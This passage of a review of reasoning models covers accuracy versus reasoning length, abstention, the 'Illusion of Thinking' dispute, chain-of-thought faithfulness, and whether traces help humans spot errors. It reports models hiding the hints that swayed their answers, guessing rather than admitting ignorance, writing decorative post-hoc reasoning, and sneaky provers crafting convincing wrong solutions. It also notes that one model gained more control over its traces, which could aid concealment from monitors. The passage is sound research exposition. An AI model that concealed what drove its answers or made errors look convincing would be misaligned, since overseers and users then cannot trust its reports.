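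Sorting answers by length can't by itself show that length causes errors, because a model that makes a mistake may write more as a result. In the budget tests, the researchers set the length to address this problem, and Claude Opus 4 still got worse on the counting questions. On logic-grid puzzles, however, the decline was much clearer when models chose their own length than when the researchers set it, so some of that decline may reflect traces that had already gone wrong.

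The same caution applies to *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which repeated the sorting method on four benchmarks. Without distracting text, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks, including a customer-service test for agents, and less accurate on the other two. With misleading passages added, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) tracked accuracy within single traces by checking which answer each partial trace supported. After a trace first reached the right answer, the chance that it remained right fell to about 20% after roughly 100 more steps. This doesn't mean that 80% of final answers were wrong, because a trace can return to the right answer later.

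Many studies find that accuracy rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to the chance of error in each added step, and find that the best length is shorter for more capable models. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead attributes the decline to the limits of the model's attention mechanism. Both accounts imply that the right amount of reasoning depends on the model as well as the task.

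### Questions that have no answer

If a dog is prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and its owner asks how much to give without saying what the dog weighs, a reliable system should ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some that lacked essential details and others that rested on a false premise or had no known answer.

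After reasoning training, two models declined to answer unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics problems with necessary information removed. Their reasoning traces often contained expressions of doubt, or an invented version of the missing detail, before ending in a definite answer. Giving one of the models, s1.1, a larger reasoning budget made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining unanswerable ones.

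Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training makes reasoning models less likely to abstain. If a developer rewards only correct final answers, a guess has some chance of earning the reward and "I don't know" has none. In a series of models released at successive stages of training, the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers did reduce abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, so they may not lack the information they need to abstain. A system prompt describing when to decline helped both ordinary and reasoning models do so.

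Later work finds the problem in some newer systems. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of 6,069 robot instructions paired with images, GPT-5.4 declined less often at higher reasoning levels. On *HalluWorld*'s questions whose correct answer is "cannot determine", GPT-5.5 did best at its high reasoning setting, but did worse at low, medium and extra-high than with no reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on these questions as it reasoned more. Reasoning therefore doesn't always cause this loss, and training may be able to reverse it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an improvement from rewarding models for reasoning efficiently.

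### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, is the best-known argument that reasoning models fail on hard problems. The researchers used four puzzles that they could gradually make harder, and a program that checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

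Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to solve such problems in general.

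In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the tests measured something other than reasoning ability. At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. Some models stopped early and stated that they were keeping the answer short. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the models received zeros on puzzles that cannot be solved. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, although he ran only a few trials.

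The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Apple's revised paper omits those puzzles, along with towers of more than 12 disks. The output limit explains much less of the models' failure. Models were already failing with eight disks, typically around the 40th move, although the full solution takes only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. Cutting answers short could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move early in the list.

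Small random errors could add up over a long answer. If each token is right with probability p, all T tokens are right with probability pᵀ. At p = 0.9999, the eight-disk solution would be right about 77% of the time, so accuracy would collapse there only if the error rate were closer to one token in a thousand. Apple's researchers also reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its token choices turned off, and its accuracy still collapsed.

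*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for only a few Hanoi moves at a time removed the pressure on output length, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles it did far better than Apple's results had suggested, solving them with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

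Lawsen's finding that models could write a program to solve the puzzle is compatible with the finding by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple that models could not reliably carry out the algorithm by hand. The Apple team excluded tools because they wanted to test whether models could work through the steps themselves. The program is the better choice for someone who only needs the puzzle solved.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue", and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The article gives no new puzzle scores to support his claim, and Apple did not make its researchers available. Kambhampati thinks the collapse marks the limit of how many steps a model's training has taught it to follow,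 and accepts that this limit has risen in newer models, though unevenly. Running the original puzzles on current models, without tools and well past eight disks, would help settle the two men's disagreement about whether a limit remains.

### Which tasks are likely to gain

Reasoning is most likely to help when the question contains everything needed and the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can write down exactly. A good test is whether a programmer could write code to solve the problem, given a precise statement of it. Tax calculations, timetables and logic puzzles pass this test. If the calculation is long, the model should write the code and let a computer run it.

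When a model lacks a fact, it needs to look it up, and reasoning can keep it from doing so. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that concluded during its reasoning that it couldn't access an online document, and never searched for it. In other runs, reasoning led the agent to do a calculation in its trace instead of using the code tool, or to search for confirmation of what it already assumed. Without reasoning, the same agent used the tools correctly.

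Extra reasoning is riskier when the task depends on a pattern that is hard to put into words, when the prompt contains a lot of irrelevant material, or when the question may have no answer. Removing the irrelevant text, adding a few solved examples, or explicitly allowing the model to answer "I don't know" can reduce the risk. On questions about what other people believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that a moderate amount of reasoning worked best and models did better when they worked out an answer before looking at the options.

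The best setting differs between models, so developers should try several on a sample of their own tasks, including some that can't be answered. They should run each task more than once and count false answers separately from refusals.

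## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A reasoning trace is often a partial account of how the model reached its answer. It tends to be a better account when the question is hard for the model. Researchers can't directly measure how good the account is, so they rely on indirect tests, whose results sometimes conflict.

### What faithfulness means

A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate this property from the other qualities of a good explanation. They also wanted a graded measure, because they thought a yes-or-no definition set an unrealistic standard.

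Faithfulness is different from correctness. The heater trace with the old 24-cent rate led to bad advice, but it was faithful if the model really did get its advice from that rate. A model can also write flawless arithmetic in support of an answer that it took from somewhere else. FaithCoT-Bench, a set of traces with human labels, has many examples of both. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, give these counts for its four models:

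| | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

Annotators judged the trace unfaithful for 45% of wrong answers, compared with 14% of correct ones. They still considered it faithful for more than half of the wrong answers.

Sometimes a reader only needs the reasoning to be correct. A mathematician, for example, can check a proof line by line without needing to know how the model found it. Faithfulness matters when the reader wants to know what else affected the answer, such as whether an applicant's postcode influenced a loan decision that the trace attributes to income.

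Being able to predict or detect a model's behaviour from its trace is also different from knowing that the trace is faithful. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used one model to detect when a hint had changed another model's answer. The monitor did well on a small set of cases, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer. The monitor's success therefore gave no evidence that the traces were faithful.

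### Planting a hint

One common test adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions it. In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered E to an algebra question without a hint. When given a hint towards the correct answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint, so someone reading only the trace would have had no reason to suspect there was one.

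In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits the method of testing traces with hints to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer influenced models without appearing in their traces. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

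Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

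These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied a second method to the same traces. This method searched for telltale phrases, then used a vote of three other models to classify any trace without a match.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and vote |
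|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag lists this answer as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The largest gap comes from traces that mention the professor without clearly relying on the professor's view. The phrase search counts any mention, but Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. The method also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B is first of 12 under phrase search and vote, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% in Chen and colleagues' study to 74.8% in Young's is therefore weak evidence of progress. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed between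 the studies.

Some problems would remain even with a perfect judge. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out the hint does not by itself prove a trace unfaithful. The hint might steer the model towards a calculation that then produces the answer, in which case the trace would omit one cause but report the rest accurately. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a single change of answer doesn't prove that the hint caused it.

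Results with harmful hints may not carry over to helpful ones. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases, but helpful hints in less than 2%.

### Cutting and altering steps

Researchers can also change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the people own at least four. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead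 of 7.2%, so it was evidently using the written numbers.

Lanham and colleagues also cut traces off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. On algebra problems, the model's answer with the full trace differed from its answer with no trace more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the answers differed less than 10% of the time, so the reasoning there may have been a justification written after the fact. The accuracy gained from written steps was a poor guide to how much the model relied on them. On a test of logical reasoning, they raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the model relied on its trace more there than on any other test except algebra.

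Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The second test matters because a step may look unnecessary only when earlier steps already contain enough to reach the answer. The step's score is the average size of the two changes:

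score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If altering a step moves the probability from 90% to 80% in the first test and from 40% to 20% in the second, the score is 0.15. The researchers called a step "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less, an average change of at most half a percentage point. In a later version of the paper, the share of decorative steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely affected Nemotron's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

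Many of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and some were passages where the model appeared to check its own work. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer. So a reader who sees "let me verify this" in a trace can't assume the check would have caught an error.

### Asking the question in reverse

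Hints and altered traces are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary comparison questions, swapping the two things being compared. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In a typical trace, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When the researchers asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those attempts, it reasoned that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

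Each argument looks reasonable alone, but the model applied a different standard to each question and so could answer no both times. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for this pattern in 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

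The researchers have not ruled out that the rewording instead changed which facts the model recalled. But they found that the model's internal state partly encoded the lean towards yes or no before any reasoning began, which favours their explanation. The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but they show only that these models rarely contradict themselves in this way. A model could answer both versions consistently and still leave out of its reasoning what determined its answers.

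### Reading the answer before it appears

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the answer in the numbers the model computes internally. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads these numbers partway through a trace and predicts the model's final answer. They compared the probe with two other methods. In one, they cut the trace off and made the model answer. In the other, they gave the partial trace to a second model, which reported whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

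The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers matched the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace. The model reading the trace could not identify the answer from the text until much later. The tested models wrote what read like deliberation when their answers were already largely settled.

On GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science test, all three methods instead started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the reader of the text improved at almost the same rate. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two rates differed more, so its text was a less accurate guide to how it reached its answers, even on hard questions.

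A probe can find information that the model never uses, so its success alone doesn't prove that the model had reached an answer. The forced answers are stronger evidence because the model produced them. Stopping each trace once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

Some of the apparent deliberation was real. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in traces where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, though not always at the same point.

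### The case for trusting explanations

The contrast between easy and hard questions fits the serial-computation explanation of why written steps help. According to that explanation, a model must do some of its computation in the trace when a problem is too hard for a single pass. A person may still be unable to follow that computation by reading the trace, as the experiments with dots and swapped maze traces showed.

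Which tasks count as hard also changes as models improve. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded". On those tasks, the trace need not include the reasoning that produced the answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer more direct evidence that explanations are informative. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one of their seven datasets, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Another model then predicted the first model's judgement of a patient who differed in one or two characteristics, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the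 share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because it cuts errors by 0.09 / 0.30. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. So a model's explanation seems to contain some information about that particular model, not just a sensible argument for the answer. Most of the tests used explanations addressed to the user, but tests with reasoning traces led to the same conclusion.

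Even with the best explanations, nearly two thirds of the prediction errors remained, and between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The tests covered only yes-or-no style decisions about closely similar cases.

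### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

To validate a test of faithfulness, researchers need traces whose faithfulness they already know. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no such gold standard exists for a model's underlying reasoning and treats current measures as proxies. According to Angdembay and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) worked around this by constructing cases in which the truth was known, and found that tests based on altering the trace did worse than chance.

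Angdembay and colleagues got a similar result by comparing faithfulness tests with the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench. They scored each test by how often it rated a random unfaithful trace as less faithful than a random faithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. A standard test that removes steps and measures the effect on the answer scored 0.349, which means it tended to rate unfaithful traces as more faithful than faithful ones.

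The researchers suggest a plausible reason. A model that has really solved a problem can often still reach the answer when a step is removed, while a made-up justification may be so closely tied to its answer that removing a step changes the result. The human labels are judgements and could be wrong, but mistaken labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the test also failed on traces that the researchers had shown to depend on a hint.

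Tests that cut or alter steps therefore measure how much the answer depends on the text, not whether the text accurately describes how the model reached the answer. The 30% to 60% of steps found to be decorative had little effect on the answer, but some of them may accurately describe work that the model also did internally.

The best detector in the comparison was a language model that read the question and the trace. It scored 0.830 when the answer was correct but only 0.679 when the answer was wrong, which was where most of the unfaithful traces were. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) likewise found that the performance of faithfulness tests varied with the task and the model. A model's faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test and task produced it.

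### What users see and what developers disclose

Users of the leading commercial models usually can't read the raw trace. OpenAI has kept its reasoning models' raw traces private since 2024, and Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Davies and Bearman say traces are kept secret because competitors could train their own models on them and because they sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

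Users typically get a summary instead. Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove the hesitation, backtracking and self-correction that would help a reader judge how confident to be. It can also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add unsupported claims. They did not measure how often these problems occur.

The final answer may reveal even less than the trace. In Young's hint experiments, a rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

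Outsiders therefore depend largely on what developers publish about faithfulness. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's recent reports show some unfaithful reasoning in every model, but less in more powerful ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces were less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. It also found that the model had more control over the content of its traces, which could make them easier to use for concealment. Google DeepMind reported on how readable its traces were, but its safety reports did not cover faithfulness systematically.

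The companies use different definitions and mostly private tests, so their results can't be compared directly. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outside evaluators access to the raw traces. Several developers did this in a pilot assessment in early 2026, sharing their traces with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

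## Does seeing the reasoning help people catch mistakes?

Seeing a model's reasoning helps people catch mistakes when the reasoning makes the answer easier to check. Often it doesn't, and a fluent explanation can make people more confident in an answer, whether or not it is correct.

Whether a reasoning trace helps people catch mistakes is a separate question from whether it is faithful. Suppose a model takes a wrong answer from a planted hint and then writes a calculation to justify it. The trace is unfaithful, but the calculation must contain an error to reach that answer, and a careful reader can find it. In contrast, the heater trace may have been faithful, but a tenant who didn't know the current electricity rate would have had no reason to doubt it.

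### When an explanation makes checking cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In one example, an AI states whether any path leads through a maze. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, the person can check it in seconds. On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. The numerical weights of a large linear model are a faithful account of how it reached its output, but nobody could use them to check an answer.

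Small changes to the task can remove the benefit. If the drawn path runs through a wall, another path may still exist, so a bad explanation doesn't prove the answer wrong. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't show whether that exit is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each.

Even an inaccurate AI can be useful when its answers are easy to check. Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time and the AI only 10%, but the person can always tell from the AI's explanation whether its answer is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the other problems alone, so their accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

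Fok and Weld list 29 experiments in which an AI advised people. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score.

Most of the unhelpful explanations showed which words or features had influenced the AI. The AI might highlight a film review's praise for the special effects and label the review positive, even though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The pattern across experiments is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and all the experiments predate reasoning models.

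### Longer explanations raise confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. They measured how often people gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

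People scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, some responses contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", while others added a short or long rationale. Longer responses made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long rationales and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results may not apply to an expert working through a reasoning trace, because most participants lacked the knowledge to check the content and the models wrote their explanations after choosing an answer.

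People responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated the chance that an answer was right more accurately and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate.

### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

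Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of how well a justification, meaning the reasoning shown to the user, helps a rater judge an answer. The measure compares judgements made from the question and answer alone with judgements made with the justification in view. Let G be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let c₀ be 1 if the judgement without the justification is right, and cⱼ be 1 if the judgement with it is right. Balanced verifiability is then

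v_bal = ¼ [P(cⱼ=1 | G=0, c₀=0) + P(cⱼ=1 | G=0, c₀=1) + P(cⱼ=1 | G=1, c₀=0) + P(cⱼ=1 | G=1, c₀=1)]

The first two terms cover wrong answers and the last two cover correct ones. In each pair, one term covers answers that people misjudged without the justification, and the other covers answers they judged correctly without it.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a rater accepts everything. The rater's judgements are 90% accurate, but the rater catches no wrong answers, so the first two terms are 0. The last two are 1, which gives v_bal = (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, the same score as random guessing.

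Zhu and colleagues tested 19 students who had passed a screening test in mathematics. The students judged whether a model's answers to competition problems were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw eight answers with the justification and eight without. Their accuracy was 0.836 without the justification and 0.809 with it. The difference was about four judgements out of 152 in each condition, which is too small to show that justifications do harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

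These students could already check most answers on their own. Justifications helped weaker raters far more. When three small language models had to judge without reasoning first, seeing the justification raised their accuracy from 0.550 to 0.848.

The same three models stood in for people in the rest of the study. Their agreement with the students was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using these raters, the researchers compared seven models on five benchmarks and found that more accurate models tended to give less verifiable justifications. The table gives the results for GSM8K, the school word problems. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that raters caught when they could see the justification.

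| Model | Accuracy | v_bal | Caught, where the judgement without it was wrong | Caught, where the judgement without it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 46.9% | 72.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 50.6% | 76.8% |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 7.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 7.3% | 26.3% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 22.3% | 42.9% |
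| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 15.7% | 35.5% |

There were exceptions. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama4-Maverick was right 90.3% of the time and also had the highest v_bal, 0.833.

The low scores could be due to harder questions rather than more persuasive justifications from stronger models. A model that is 98% accurate makes only about four errors in 200 questions, and these are probably on questions that are hard for the rater too. Accounting for the rater's judgement without the justification corrects for this only roughly. A better test would give raters the same questions and wrong answers, with justifications from different models.

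Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through training. In their figures, verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the first and last stages for both models on all four benchmarks, although they concluded that it barely changed. Most of the gain came when the models learned from example answers. On GSM8K, verifiability then fell after the models learned which answers people or other judges preferred. For Tulu3.1-8B, the share of wrong answers that raters caught with the justification, among those they had misjudged without it, fell from 71.7% to 60.2% at this stage. The researchers suspect that more fluent writing removed cues that had revealed errors.

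Changing only the style of a justification did not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, formal wording, shorter text and expressions of doubt where the model's internal confidence was low. Two methods that added information worked better:

- For mathematics, a model compared the response with other responses to the same question, then rewrote the justification to point out possible errors. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083, but the method didn't work consistently on factual questions.
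- For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim, and a smaller model inserted its objections into the text. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086.

In the second method, the rater partly relies on the stronger model's verdict, so the result depends on how well that model checks facts.

### Plain steps against plans and subproblems

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the format of a reasoning trace affects how well people find errors. They used GPT-5 to produce traces in six formats for arithmetic, factual and logic problems, and planted one error in some of them. Fifty participants, recruited in university classes, looked for errors and later chose the format they found most helpful. The table gives the share who chose each format, how often people reported an error in a correct trace,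 and how often those who named a faulty step named the right one.

| Format | Preferred | False alarms | Right step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for steps | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Several traces with a majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

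People preferred the planned format by a small margin but did better with plain steps. In every format, they noticed something wrong in at least 91% of the traces with a planted error. The formats differed mainly in how often people could locate the error. They named the right step in 21 of 22 cases with plain steps, compared with 12 of 21 with plans.

The other differences are less certain. Plans got only two more preference votes than plain steps, and they led to five false alarms in 26 correct traces, compared with two for plain steps. The formats also weren't tested on quite the same problems, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual questions for only two formats, subproblems and templates. Subproblems were nearly as good as plain steps for locating errors, so breaking up the reasoning doesn't always make mistakes harder to find.

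### Training models to be easier to check

Developers could also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model without this goal, rewarding it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

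Their alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover has two roles, set by its instructions. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do. Training repeats two stages:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
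2. The prover learns by reinforcement to convince that verifier. A solution with a below-average score earns a fixed penalty. A solution with an above-average score earns a reward if it suits the prover's role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and a penalty if it doesn't.

The researchers then add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and restart both models from their original weights for the next round. They want a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution a sneaky prover can produce (soundness). They prove that an ideal version of the game reaches this state at equilibrium, but real neural networks don't meet the proof's assumptions.

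Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In an example from a late round, two flatmates are splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 and rounds this up to four gallons, so each person's share comes to $100. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person owes $75.

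The training also helped people, although the verifier was only a small model. In the main test, 75 people judged solutions with the same 45-second limit. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training progressed. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. There is weaker evidence that people also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

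The helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The method needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it only on school mathematics. Training became unstable when the verifier was very small, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

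Kirchner and colleagues suggested that separating solving problems from writing checkable solutions might reduce the loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and another, the translator, to rewrite the solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, but training penalises it for making a wrong answer convincing. The solver scored 57.0% on school mathematics and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. Kim and Lee note that the original method may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing the proof.

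The translator's text does not have to describe how the solver found its answer, so this approach loses some faithfulness but is intended to make errors easier to catch. The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge them more accurately. That test is still needed because neither shorter text nor added structure reliably helped in the earlier experiments.

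## How far does retrieval reduce false statements?

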